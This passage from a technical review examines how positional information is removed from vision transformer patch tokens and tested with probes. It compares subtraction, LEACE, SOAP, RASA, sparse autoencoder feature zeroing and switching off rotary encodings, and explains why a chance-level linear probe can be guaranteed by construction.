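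SOAP damps positional components without erasing them, as long as every weight w is below one. If it shrinks a component to a tenth, a linear probe can multiply its own weight for that component by ten and make exactly the same predictions as before. More generally, the SOAP matrix is invertible when every w is below one, so one can recover the original tokens from the corrected ones, and all the positional information is still available to linear and nonlinear predictors. A w of one would require the component to have the same sign in every image at each position, which is unlikely near the middle of a left–right ramp, where the sign changes.

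In practice, training may not give the probe the larger weight it needs to offset the damping. With a penalty on squared weights, a weight ten times larger is penalized a hundred times as much, and a short training run may end before the weight has grown enough. Probe accuracy can then drop after SOAP even though the information is intact. Whitening the corrected tokens before fitting the probe avoids this because it undoes the damping.

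Nearest-neighbour methods have no weights to adjust. They compare tokens by distance or angle, and shrinking a component to a tenth of its size makes it contribute a hundredth as much to a squared distance. This explains how SOAP can help with matching patches while all the position information remains readable.

The results with trained heads in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise* fit this account. SOAP changed the top-1 accuracy of two kinds of trained classifier, and the mean score of a linear segmentation head, by at most 0.1 percentage points. But this doesn't test the objection directly, because these heads predict objects and can ignore an unhelpful component whether or not SOAP has shrunk it. Deleting the component entirely might have changed the results just as little. A position probe on the corrected tokens would settle the question, but the paper does not report one.

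### Gains in segmentation and matching

RASA and SOAP are meant to improve performance on tasks that use patch tokens directly, such as segmentation. The usual measure for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area of their union, averaged over classes.

*Franca* reports its largest gains when RASA is combined with fine-tuning at higher resolution. When patches were labelled by their nearest neighbours, the combination raised the base-sized Franca model from 31.6 to 35.0 mIoU on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, and the large model from 34.5 to 39.6. In a separate test of RASA alone on the base model, the score rose from 35.0 to 35.3 on ADE20K and from 76.2 to 76.7 on Pascal VOC. With a trained linear head, the scores did not change. Nearly all of the gain on ADE20K therefore seems to come from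 the fine-tuning, whose data included images from both datasets.

Even the 0.3-point improvement is uncertain. In the test that varied the number of rounds, the ADE20K score was 34.2 after one round and 34.8 after six, both below the 35.0 without RASA. It reached 35.3 after eight rounds and fell to 35.1 after ten. The improvement therefore depends on the number of rounds, and the 0.5-point difference between six and eight rounds is larger than the improvement itself.

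SOAP's most impressive numbers come from TokenCut, which splits an image into foreground and background by the similarity of its patches. On the ECSSD dataset, the reported overlap with the true foreground rose from 66.1 to 78.1 for CAPI and from 63.9 to 72.6 for DINOv2. But the authors also changed how TokenCut decides which of the two parts is the foreground. Normally it picks the part that contains the patch with the largest absolute value. The new rule uses a principal component that responds to prominent objects. An appendix gives the SOAP results under both rules:

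| Model | Uncorrected | SOAP, usual rule | SOAP, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| DINOv3 | 29.1 | 25.1 | 33.7 |
| iBOT | 56.2 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| CAPI | 66.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| MAE | 71.1 | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| Franca | 64.9 | 70.8 | 77.0 |

The paper does not state which rule produced the uncorrected scores, but it describes them as out-of-the-box performance, which suggests the usual rule. If so, most of the improvement for DINOv2 and CAPI came from the new rule, damping alone made DINOv3 worse, and only Franca gained much from damping.

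Nearest-neighbour tests don't involve a foreground rule and are easier to interpret. On ADE20K, SOAP improved all six models with masked training, by 0.3 points for CAPI to 0.8 for MAE. On Pascal VOC, the gains were 0.4 to 2.4 points. Accuracy at classifying whole ImageNet images from the neighbours of their patches rose by 1.3 points for MAE and by less than half a point for the others. DINO's results stayed the same because SOAP found no components to damp. These small but consistent gains suggest that position adds some noise to patch matching, and that weakening about two components removes part of it.

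The paper also compares SOAP with RASA on Franca, using the published RASA weights. TokenCut's overlap score was 68.2 with RASA and 77.0 with SOAP. If the RASA result used the usual foreground rule, it should be compared with 70.8 rather than 77.0, which reduces the gap from 8.8 points to 2.6. The RASA figures may also contain an error, because the paper prints the same value for the overlap and for a second measure that is several points higher in the other rows. On ImageNet classification the two methods differ by only 0.2 points. SOAP may still have an advantage in matching, because it acts on the components with high variance, which dominate distances. A probe's weights, by contrast, can point in a direction where tokens vary little, as in the two-number example.

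### When to subtract and when to project

LEACE has to infer position from the token. With patch tokens this is unnecessary, because the user always knows which grid cell a token came from. EleutherAI, a research group that co-developed LEACE, shows in a note on this case that a known label allows a smaller edit. If z is the label, the closest tokens that have no covariance with it are

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁺ (z − average of z),

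where Σ_xz is the covariance between tokens and labels and Σ_zz the covariance of the labels. This is what remains after predicting the token from its label by least squares. When the label is a grid position, the best such prediction is the average token at that position, so the formula reduces to subtracting the positional factor.

A short proof shows that subtracting a(p), the average at position p minus the overall mean m, blocks linear prediction of position with the smallest mean squared change to the tokens. To block linear prediction, the edited tokens must have the same average c at every position, so the average at position p must move from m + a(p) to c. The mean squared length of the individual changes at p is at least the squared length of this average move, with equality only if every token at p shifts by the same vector. The total over all positions is smallest when c = m,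 so the shift is −a(p). Subtraction also deletes no dimension, so content that lies in the same direction as position survives.

This method's weakness is that the edit depends on position. EleutherAI warns that this can make a label easier for nonlinear predictors to extract, as the four-number example in the previous section shows. Before subtraction, someone who saw one number could name the side in 75% of cases, since only a 5 occurred on both sides. After subtraction, the number's absolute value always identifies the side, because it is 1 on the left and 3 on the right. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited in this way often extracted the label better than networks trained on the original data.

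A fixed matrix avoids this problem. It maps equal tokens to equal tokens, so it can lose information about position but can't add any. In the four-number example, though, the only projection that removes position deletes the single number, and all the content with it.

| Method | What it acts on | Dimensions lost, of 768 | Needs the patch's position in use | Can a linear probe still read the grid position? |
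|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Average difference between positions | 0 | Yes | No |
| RASA, 8 rounds | Weights of row and column heads | At most 16 | No | Possibly, from curved patterns |
| SOAP | A few high-scoring components | 0 | No | Yes |
| LEACE on row and column | Covariance with two coordinates | 2 | No | Possibly, from curved patterns |
| LEACE on all positions | Covariance with each position | Up to 195 | No | No |

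The two "No" entries in the last column hold for the images used to calculate the averages or covariances, but only approximately for new images.

Subtraction is usually better for studying a frozen model, because it changes the tokens least and the model can't adapt to the traces it leaves. EleutherAI makes the same recommendation. A fixed projection is safer if someone will train a nonlinear network on the cleaned tokens, since that network could learn to use those traces. Projection is also more practical when image sizes vary, because the same matrix applies to a token from any grid, while a 14 by 14 set of positional factors has no entry for most cells of a 37 by 37 grid. The projection may still remove less positional information at a different resolution, because the model can encode position differently there.

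## Switching off position inside the model

Subtraction and projection edit tokens that the model has already computed. Researchers can also intervene during the computation by deleting the part of a token that holds position, or by disabling the positional encoding, and then running the remaining layers. This shows whether the model uses position and what later layers do with tokens that have lost it. Mannes and colleagues did this in publicly available vision transformers with absolute encoding, rotary encoding or both, all with a 14 by 14 grid of patches. They refer to the 12 layers as blocks and number them from 0, so block 2 is the third layer. A measurement "at block 2" describes the tokens that enter that block.

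### Shuffling the content and comparing neighbours

The content of photographs reveals position, so a probe can find some position information even in a model without positional encoding. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026) introduced two tools for dealing with this.

One method shuffles the content while position stays in place. After the model turns each patch into a vector, the experimenter shuffles the 196 vectors among the 196 slots of the grid. The top-left slot still receives the position vector or the rotations for the top-left corner, but its content may now be grass from the bottom of the picture. If the experimenter uses a new random order for each image, each slot receives every kind of content over many images, so whatever its tokens have in common must come from position.

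The other tool is the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC), which measures whether patches that are close on the grid have similar tokens:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity S between the tokens of every pair of slots. A grid of 196 slots has 19,110 pairs.
2. Calculate the distance D for every pair, as the number of rows plus the number of columns between them.
3. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between S and −D over all the pairs. This compares only the order of the values, not their size.

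In a strip of three patches, if the two neighbouring pairs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the two end patches have a similarity of 0.3, SSDC is 0.87. It is below 1 because the neighbouring pairs are equally far apart but differ in similarity. If the end patches instead have a similarity of 0.95, SSDC is −0.87.

Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so SSDC is a poor measure of positional encoding unless one also shuffles the content. Mannes found that untrained models with no positional encoding score 0.57 to 0.64 on ordinary photographs. With shuffled content, trained models without an encoding score close to zero. So do models with position vectors that were trained with patches in a new random order in every batch, so that a slot's vector never indicated where its patch came from.

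A shuffled photograph is unlike the images the model was trained on, so its tokens may contain a different amount of position information from those of an intact photograph. The results below for SSDC and for the exact-position, row and column classifiers come from shuffled images, whereas the classification accuracies come from ordinary ones.

### Row and column features in models with absolute encoding

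Absolute encoding adds position before the first layer, so the spatial structure appears early. In the supervised ViT-B/16, SSDC reaches 93% of its peak by block 2. Mannes and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens at that block. This is a network that rewrites each token x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + e.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activation in this token, and e is the error, the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The dictionary had 3,840 features, and each token could use 64 of them.

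To find the positional features, the authors averaged each feature's activation at every grid position. They measured row selectivity by dividing a feature's average in its strongest row by its average over the whole grid. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 1, and one that is active in only one row scores 14. They scored columns the same way, and for each position kept the most row-selective and the most column-selective of the features that favour it.

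Many positions share a feature, so this produced only 20 features in the supervised model and 18 to 24 in the three others (DINO, AugReg and SAM). The supervised model's features together work much like a coordinate system. Nine of the ten row features each cover one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the ten column features do the same for columns.

The authors then set the activations of these features to zero, a few at a time, and trained a new linear probe for exact position after each step. For the supervised model, with a chance level of 0.5%, they report:

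| Edit at block 2 | Exact-position accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction, nothing zeroed | 99.7% |
| 20 random features zeroed | 99.1% |
| 4 positional features zeroed | 95.9% |
| 8 positional features zeroed | 60.5% |
| 12 positional features zeroed | 44.0% |
| 16 positional features zeroed | 33.2% |
| All 20 positional features zeroed | 22.9% |

The paper's main text gives 99.7% as the accuracy of the unmodified model, but the appendix shows that this is the value after reconstruction.

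Switching off the first four features makes little difference, presumably because the probe can still identify a missing band by the absence of all the others. Once several bands are missing, the probe can no longer tell them apart.

The random control in the table is a weak test. The positional features are active in 14–31% of tokens, whereas the median feature is active in less than 0.5%, so zeroing a random set changes very little. A second control used random sets that matched the positional features in how often and how strongly they are active. Probe accuracy stayed at 96% or above in all four models when a matched set was zeroed, so the loss of accuracy is specific to the positional features.

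Row and column features are largely separate. In the supervised model, zeroing only the row features lowered the R² of a regression on the row number from 0.99 to 0.52, but lowered the R² of the column regression by at most 0.001. Zeroing the column features lowered the column R² from 0.99 to 0.71.

This method erases position only partially. An accuracy of 22.9% is about 46 times chance, and two reruns on fewer images gave 16.6% and 21.5%. In the other models, the full removal left accuracy between 4.3% and 29.3%. Subtracting the average token at each position would have brought a linear probe to chance on the same tokens. The autoencoder has the advantage of isolating a few features that one can move around inside the model, which makes a causal test possible.

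### When the probe and SSDC disagree

Zeroing the features in the autoencoder's output changes the token in two ways. It removes the positional features, and it also drops the error e, which holds 11–14% of the tokens' variance in these models. To isolate the first change, Mannes and colleagues added the error back, which gives

x − Σ fᵢ dᵢ,

with the sum running over the positional features only. Each cell below gives SSDC and then the accuracy of the exact-position probe.

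| Model | No edit | Features zeroed, error dropped | Features zeroed, error added back | Position vectors permuted among slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.76 / 100% | 0.22 / 16.6% | 0.25 / 67.2% | 0.01 / 100% |
| DINO | 0.47 / 99.9% | −0.01 / 5.9% | 0.07 / 84.4% | 0.01 / 99.9% |
| AugReg | 0.75 / 100% | 0.04 / 28.4% | 0.09 / 93.2% | 0.01 / 100% |
| SAM | 0.55 / 100% | 0.21 / 8.8% | 0.23 / 57.0% | 0.00 / 100% |

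With the error added back, SSDC stays low, but the linear probe's accuracy recovers to between 57% and 93%. In AugReg, the probe still predicts the exact slot for 93% of the tokens, so checking the removal only with SSDC would understate how much position is left.

The last column, which involves no autoencoder, explains how this can happen. Here each slot receives the position vector of another slot, with the same reassignment for every image. Each slot still has its own vector, so a probe for exact position can learn which vector belongs to which slot. But SSDC depends on the vectors being arranged like the grid, and it falls to zero because adjacent slots no longer have similar vectors.

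Large components also dominate the cosine similarities, but a probe can put a large weight on a small component, just as it can undo SOAP's damping. Mannes shrank the position vectors of small models he had trained. With the vectors at 40% of their normal length, the first layer no longer increased SSDC. Shrinking the vectors does not make them less distinct from one another, so a probe might still have read position there, but Mannes does not report testing one.

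Probe accuracy can also drop earlier than SSDC. In the supervised model, zeroing 8 of the 20 features lowered the probe's accuracy by about 39 percentage points, but most of the fall in SSDC came when the last few features were zeroed. Tokens can lose the detail needed to identify their exact slot while still resembling nearby tokens.

Position information can remain in an autoencoder's reconstruction error even when that error is small. An autoencoder learns mainly to minimise squared error, so it can leave out a component that varies little, even if a probe could read position from it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different linearly readable properties. In three pairs of autoencoders for the language model GPT-2, adding a penalty for lost readouts reduced the readout loss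 by 10.6–11.4% without worsening reconstruction.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that, in language models, about half of a sparse autoencoder's error can be predicted linearly from the original activation, so the error is not just random noise. A paper that uses an autoencoder to remove position should therefore state whether the cleaned tokens include the error. Leaving it out makes the tokens look cleaner but also discards any content it holds.

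### Swapping features to test whether the model uses them

Zeroing the features also lowers the model's classification accuracy. The drop alone doesn't show that the model needs position, because a token with 20 features missing is abnormal in other ways. Mannes and colleagues therefore moved the features' activations between patches, which keeps the values realistic. They added the error back throughout, so that only the chosen features changed.

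One swap gives each patch the positional features of the patch at the same position in another image, so the features still indicate the correct position. The other swap exchanges positional features among the patches of a single image, so they indicate the wrong position. If the model uses these features for position, only the second swap should do much harm.

| Edit at block 2 | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
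|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Features from the same patch of another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| Features from another patch of the same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |
| Positional features zeroed | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Matched random features zeroed | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |

The first swap lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. The second lowered it by 24.8, 24.2 and 31.4 points more than the first did. DINO is not in this test because it has no classifier. In one example, the second swap changed the model's prediction from coffee pot to water jug for the same image.

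This is good evidence that the classifier depends on the position these features encode, because the features were selected only by where on the grid they are active, which did not favour features that affect the output. However, the drop probably overstates the effect of losing position. After the second swap, a probe can still read the true position from the rest of the token in 50–90% of cases, so the network receives two contradictory signals. Zeroing the features removes one signal without contradicting the other, and in SAM it lowers accuracy only about half as much as the second swap.

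These models also use position in ways other than through the features. Removing the position vectors before the first layer lowered accuracy to 24.9% in the supervised model, 28.3% in AugReg and 40.0% in SAM, far lower than when the features were zeroed at block 2. Some of the difference may come from how the first two layers use position, and some from position information outside the features.

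None of these drops shows how much position information the task itself requires, because the models had learned to rely on their encoding. Small models that Mannes trained from scratch on a 100-class subset of ImageNet reached 56.8% accuracy without any position encoding and 64.1% with learned position vectors.

In *Geometry without Position*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) used the tokens to match patches between the two views of a stereo pair, and measured the average error in the offset between the views. Removing DINOv2's position vectors raised the error from 12.6 to 38.1, and shuffling them separately in each view raised it to 65.3. When both views had the same shuffle, the error was 9.9, lower than in the unmodified model.

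As with the permuted vectors above, each slot had kept a distinct mark, but here both views shared it. Matching points in a stereo pair often lie near the same slot, so a model can keep its errors small by matching equal marks, without recognising the content. Good matching therefore doesn't imply that the tokens are free of position, and position may have helped here.

### Switching off the rotations

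Rotary models need a different intervention because they don't add a position vector that an autoencoder could isolate. Mannes and colleagues did try an autoencoder on them. In naver ViT-B, their name for the base-sized model trained with the recipe of Heo and colleagues, passing the tokens through the autoencoder raised SSDC by up to 0.21 before they had removed any feature. The autoencoder's most selective features scored at most 3.4, whereas the positional features of the absolute models had average scores between 5.2 and 9.8.

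They switched off the rotations instead. When a plane's rotation angle is zero, its contribution to the attention score is Re[q · k*], which depends on the two tokens but not on the distance between them. The rest of the attention head works as before, and restoring the angle reverses the change exactly. Rows and columns have separate planes, so this method can switch off either axis in any block or head. In the mixed version of rotary encoding, switching off the row axis would require setting the row rate to zero in every plane, rather than in selected planes.

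With every rotation off, SSDC at block 4 was 0.011 to 0.018 in all four rotary models, and the row and column probes were right 7.5–8.1% of the time, close to the chance level of 7.1%. The network's design guarantees this result. Without rotations, attention doesn't distinguish between slots, so if every image has its own random order of patches, the tokens have the same distribution at every slot. This makes the tokens statistically independent of their slots, but only when the patches are shuffled.

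As expected, switching off the row rotations in naver ViT-B lowered the row probe from 65.5% to 7.8% and left the column probe at about 63%. The separation was less clean in DINOv3, where the same change lowered the column probe from 77.2% to 70.3%.

As a control, switching off 16 random planes in naver ViT-B left both probes at about 41%, so much more position information remained than after removing one axis completely. Yet SSDC fell to 0.05, below the 0.16 without row rotations and the 0.23 without column rotations. Judged by SSDC alone, the random removal would seem the most thorough of the three. The control used a single random draw, and the random planes turn at different speeds from the row or column planes.

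Removing all the rotations also lowers the classification accuracy of naver ViT-B from 84.6% to 38.8%, so this is a way to study the model, not a practical way to obtain clean tokens. Pawlowsky and colleagues retrain with an encoding based on distance, which at least lets the network adapt to the change.

### How later layers rebuild position

The most important result for anyone who cleans tokens partway through a rotary model comes from switching the rotations off and on again. Mannes and colleagues disabled them in blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6. With shuffled content, the tokens that enter block 6 contain no position information at all. To measure how much spatial structure came back, the authors rescaled SSDC as

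(observed − floor) / (intact − floor),

where the floor is the value with all rotations off. The result is 0 if nothing returns and 1 if SSDC reaches its normal value. By block 11, it was between 0.50 and 0.71 in the four models.

Less position information returns when fewer layers with rotations remain. In naver ViT-B, the value was 1.02 when the rotations were off only in blocks 0 to 2, 0.71 for blocks 0 to 5, 0.28 for blocks 0 to 8 and 0.13 for blocks 0 to 9. The corresponding values in DINOv3 were 0.81, 0.50, 0.24 and 0.08. Recovery appears less complete when measured with the probes than with SSDC. With one axis disabled in blocks 0 to 5, the probe for that axis regained 21–47% of its normal advantage over the floor.

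Removing position from the features at one layer therefore doesn't keep it out of later layers. If someone subtracts position from the tokens of a rotary model at block 6 and lets the model continue, attention in the later blocks will add it back. A probe at block 6 can't detect this because it happens after that block. The subtraction has to come after the last layer that runs, or the rotations in all the remaining layers have to be turned off as well.

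Rotations supply only the offsets between patches, so the later layers need a reference point to recover absolute rows and columns. The high probe accuracy for edge patches suggests that the image border provides one. The class token and DINOv3's four register tokens, which receive no rotation, could also provide one. When Mannes and colleagues prevented the patches from attending to these tokens, the row and column probes at block 4 were still right for 72–91% of edge patches, so the border can serve as a reference without them.

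The extra tokens do contribute, though. Blocking attention to them lowered exact-position accuracy at block 4 from 28.4% to 11.5% in naver ViT-B and from 31.9% to 5.5% in DINOv3. Discarding the edge patches before an analysis wouldn't solve the problem either, because the unmodified models' row and column probes are above chance even at the centre of the grid.

Some attention heads contribute more than others to rebuilding position information. The researchers kept one head's rotations off in blocks 6 to 11 while the other heads recovered from the earlier interruption. In naver ViT-B, doing this to head 6 lowered the row probe's score by 5.2 percentage points and the column probe's by 0.1. Classification accuracy fell by 4.3 points, more than for any other head, but by only 0.5 points when the early rotations had been on. The model depends on this head mainly when the early layers lack position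 information. Switching off a single component in an intact model can therefore make it look unimportant, because other components already supply the same information.

Models with absolute encoding don't rebuild position in this way, because they add it only once. Zeroing the features at block 2 and dropping the error left exact-position accuracy in the supervised model at 21.5% at that block and 3.2% at block 11. Low accuracy in a late layer doesn't by itself show that the removal worked, because the unmodified model also falls to 8.1% at block 11. *Into the Rabbit Hull* likewise found that exact position becomes hard to decode after layer 8 in unmodified DINOv2. SAM is a better test because exact position can still be decoded from its unmodified tokens with 91.3% accuracy at block 11. Removing the features reduces this to 11.7%.

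In a model with both position vectors and rotations, removing the vectors left SSDC at the floor until block 3, but the rotations then raised it to 0.42 by block 11, about the same as in the unmodified model. A user has to check for every source of position, including any that a later layer might apply.

### Limitations of the study

Mannes and colleagues compare the two encodings only qualitatively, because the effects of zeroing features and disabling rotations are not on the same scale. The models also differ in training, and only one pair, DeiT-III with absolute encoding and naver ViT-B with rotary encoding, shares a recipe. Both classify about 84.6% of the test images correctly, and they show the expected contrast, with an SSDC at block 0 of 0.57 for DeiT-III and 0.03 for naver ViT-B.

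All the models are small or base-sized, and the main experiments use images of 224 by 224 pixels. In another test at 320 by 320, SSDC at the last block fell by about a third in the three models trained at 224, while their accuracy barely changed. The authors think the measure became less sensitive, so a low SSDC at high resolution is weaker evidence that position is absent.

They also acknowledge that their features don't account for all the position information a probe can read, and that they can't yet explain how the heads that rebuild position work. They use "head" to mean a group of six heads, those with the same number in six consecutive blocks, although these share no weights. Disabling heads one at a time in single blocks would show which ones restore position, but they did not test this.

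## What a chance-level linear probe proves

If a linear probe can predict position from the original tokens but not from the cleaned ones, the removal appears to have worked, unless the method guarantees that result. Some methods, such as subtracting the average token at each position, force the best linear probe to chance on the images used for the removal, whatever the cleaned tokens contain. When a paper uses this subtraction and reports a chance-level probe on the same images, the result shows only that the subtraction was computed correctly.

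### Equal averages leave only a constant guess

The result follows from the theorem in *LEACE* mentioned in the first section: a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same for every class. Here the classes are the grid positions. For subtraction, the important part is that equal averages imply linear guardedness.

The proof applies to any probe with scores Wx + b and any loss L that is convex in those scores. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values at several points is at least its value at the average point. For example, the squares of −1 and 1 average 1, while the average of −1 and 1 is 0, whose square is 0. Cross-entropy, which logistic probes minimise, is convex, and so are squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

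Let x̄(p) be the average token at position p, and m the overall mean. Then

average loss over all tokens

= average over p of [ average of L(Wx + b, p) over the tokens at p ]

≥ average over p of L(W x̄(p) + b, p)

= average over p of L(Wm + b, p).

The first line groups the tokens by position. The inequality is Jensen's, applied at each position, and it holds because the average of a linear score is the score of the average token. The last step replaces x̄(p) with m, because the average token is the same at every position. The result is the loss of a predictor that gives every token the same scores, Wm + b. No linear probe can therefore have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

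The reverse direction explains what a logistic probe learns from ordinary tokens. Suppose that all P positions are equally common and the probe starts with zero weights, so that it gives each position a probability of 1/P. The derivative of the average cross-entropy with respect to the weight vector for position p is then

(m − x̄(p)) / P = −a(p) / P,

where a(p) is the positional factor. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so its first step turns each weight vector towards the positional factor for its position. If any positional factor differs from zero, this step (if small enough) lowers the loss below that of the constant guess. If all of them are zero, the derivative is zero too. Cross-entropy is convex in the weights as well, so a point where the derivative vanishes is a global minimum, and no amount of further training can improve on it.

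### Applying the theorem to the content residual

The content residual averages zero at every position, as shown in the section on subtraction, so it meets the theorem's condition. The theorem applies exactly even to a small sample, because its proof works for averages over 5,000 stored images as well as over an infinite population. On those images, the best logistic probe gives every position the same probability, so its accuracy is at chance.

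Whether the best linear probe beats chance depends only on the average residual at each position. If we multiplied all the residuals at the first position by 1, those at the second by 2, and so on up to 256, the averages would still be zero, so the best linear probe would still perform at chance, even though the length of a residual would now be a strong clue to its position.

Several variations on the probe are also guaranteed to fail, so reporting them all provides no more evidence than reporting one. A probe for the row alone fails because the residuals also average zero over each row. A least-squares regression on the coordinates explains none of the variance, and a linear support vector machine can't improve on a constant. Adding a penalty on large weights doesn't change the result, since zero weights minimise the penalty.

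He and colleagues observed this outcome when they used LEACE to erase facial attributes, such as blond hair, from the whole-image vectors of four vision models, including DINOv2. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the attribute gets a higher score than a random example without it, counting ties as one half. A linear probe trained and tested on the images used for the erasure scored exactly 0.5 for all 85 pairs of attributes, across five data splits and all four models. They conclude that such a probe provides no evidence about leakage on new data. A small neural network could still recover the attributes from new images.

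### The probe check in the decomposition study

The check in *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* is of this kind. For each layer, Doshi and colleagues took the patch tokens of 5,000 ImageNet images and trained one probe on the original tokens and another on the content residuals. The appendix describes the procedure for DINOv2's grid:

1. Treat each patch as a separate example labelled with one of 256 positions, which gives 5,000 × 256 = 1.28 million tokens.
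2. Train a multinomial logistic regression with cross-entropy loss and no penalty on the weights. Training uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 8,192 tokens, for 20 passes through the data (epochs).
3. Measure accuracy on all the tokens, which are the same ones the probe was trained on.

On the original tokens, probe accuracy was nearly perfect in the early layers of both models and fell to about 20% in the deepest layers. In layers 5 to 8, it was clearly higher for DINOv2 than for the supervised ViT-B/16. No theorem determines these figures, so this half of the check is an empirical result. It also shows that the probe's training procedure can find position information when that information is linearly decodable.

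On the residuals, accuracy was at chance in every layer of both models. The decomposition also used 5,000 ImageNet images, apparently the same ones the probe used. If so, the result was known in advance. A probe with 768 weights and an offset for each of 256 positions has 196,864 adjustable numbers, so testing it on its own training data would normally make it look too good. But after subtraction, the training data are the only data on which the best probe cannot beat a constant guess.

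The second probe does confirm that the authors carried out the subtraction correctly, which is easy to get wrong. The class token usually comes first in the token list, and if someone forgets to skip it when looking up the averages, each patch has its neighbour's positional factor subtracted instead of its own. The residuals then no longer average zero, and a probe would probably detect this. Using the averages from the wrong layer, or mixing up rows and columns, would leave similar traces.

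An easier way to find such mistakes is to average the residuals at each position again and check that the result is zero up to rounding error. This tests the same property as the probe, because equal averages and linear guardedness are equivalent. It requires no training, whereas a probe can miss a difference if its training stops too early.

Doshi and colleagues describe the result as "orthogonality by construction, validated empirically", and take it to establish the stronger claim that the decomposition separates position from content without leakage. Their appendix adds that chance-level accuracy verifies that "positional information is successfully removed by the factorization". In the first phrase, they acknowledge that the algebra guarantees the orthogonality, but the probe doesn't independently support it. *LEACE* shows that linear guardedness is also equivalent to zero covariance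 between the tokens and the position labels, so the orthogonality and the failed probe reflect the same fact. The result justifies only the narrower claim that no linear probe trained on a convex loss can beat a constant guess on the residuals of these images.

The difference matters for the attention analysis that follows the check. If the residuals have the same average at every position, so does any linear readout of them, such as their projection onto a query direction. But the paper's energies are based on squares of such projections, and the average square can differ between positions even when the average doesn't. The energy labelled "content–content" may therefore still vary systematically with position.

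### Three rules for four residuals

The two-position example from the section on subtraction shows how much a fitted probe can miss. The residuals were −1 and +1 on the left and −3 and +3 on the right, so both sides average zero.

A logistic probe gives each residual r a score wr + b and converts it to a probability for "right". With w = b = 0, every token gets 50%, and the average cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.6931. Any other weight does worse. For example, with w = 1 and b = 0, the loss is 1.18, because the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong side for the residual −3. The fitted probe therefore predicts the same side for every token and gets two of the four right.

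The rule "absolute value above 2" identifies the side perfectly, but a linear probe can't apply it because the absolute value is not a linear function of r.

A third rule is to say "right" whenever r itself is above 2. This linear threshold classifies three of the four tokens correctly, missing only −3.

| Score for "right" | Correct | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted logistic probe: 0 | 50% | 0.6931 |
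| Threshold at 2: r − 2 | 75% | 1.4205 |
| Threshold at 2, small weights: 0.01 × (r − 2) | 75% | 0.6933 |
| Size of r, minus 2 | 100% | 0.3133 |

A linear rule has beaten guessing with 75% accuracy, but this is consistent with the theorem, which is about convex loss. That loss depends on how far a score is on the wrong side as well as on whether it is wrong. Accuracy counts the token at −3 as a single mistake, but the token lies five units below the threshold, and its loss outweighs the gains on the other three.

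The gap between accuracy and loss can be much wider. Suppose a number on the right is +1 in 99 of 100 images and −99 in the remaining one, while a number on the left is −1 in 99 images and +99 in one. Both sides average zero, so the fitted logistic probe still gives a constant guess. Yet guessing "right" whenever the number is above zero is correct 99% of the time, and using the number itself as a score gives an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier trained directly for accuracy or ranking could find such a rule where logistic regression does not. This example depends on rare, extreme values, and the theorem doesn't establish whether real patch tokens come close to it.

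In the third row of the table, the weights are very small and the threshold rule's loss is only 0.0002 above the minimum, but the rule is still right 75% of the time. With the signs reversed, it would be right 25% of the time at almost the same loss. A probe whose training stops just short of the minimum could therefore score well above or below chance. In a real experiment with hundreds of positions, random variation between training batches can leave such small weights.

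The loss is thus the better figure to report for this check. The constant guess has a cross-entropy of log 256, or 5.545, for 256 equally frequent positions and 5.278 for 196. No linear probe can have a lower loss on the images used for the subtraction, so if one does, there is a mistake in the code. Accuracy slightly above chance is compatible with a correct subtraction if the loss is at or above the constant guess's value.

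### Predictions made from guarded tokens

Someone who uses the cleaned tokens only through linear classifiers can still recover position. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines logistic classifiers trained for another task on a representation from which a property has been erased. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of a two-class classifier cannot leak the erased property. With more classes, the predictions can leak a lot about the property and in some cases reveal it completely.

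The four residuals show how this is possible. Suppose three classes have the linear scores −r − 2, 0 and r − 2, and each token goes to the class with the highest score. The residual −3 then goes to the first class, −1 and +1 to the second, and +3 to the third, so the second class contains exactly the tokens from the left. Each score is linear and has the same average on both sides, but the side can be recovered because choosing the highest score is nonlinear.

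A segmentation head also computes a linear score for each class from a patch token and chooses the highest. The theorem doesn't prevent a head trained on content residuals from producing label maps that depend on position in ways the content doesn't explain. The assumptions in the two-class result matter too, because the threshold "above 2" gives a two-class prediction from linearly guarded numbers, and that prediction depends on the side.

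### When the probe is informative

A linear probe is a useful test if the removal method does not determine its result in advance. This depends on whether the method makes the average representation the same at every position. The table shows the result for a probe that predicts the exact grid position and is trained and tested on the data used for the removal.

| Removal method | Outcome for the best logistic probe |
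|---|---|
| Subtracting the average at each position | Chance, guaranteed |
| LEACE with all positions as labels | Chance, guaranteed |
| Spectral attribute removal, all directions | Chance, guaranteed |
| Spectral attribute removal, strongest directions only | Open |
| LEACE with row and column as labels | Open |
| RASA | Open |
| SOAP, all weights below one | Same loss as before the correction, guaranteed |
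| Zeroing features of a sparse autoencoder | Open |

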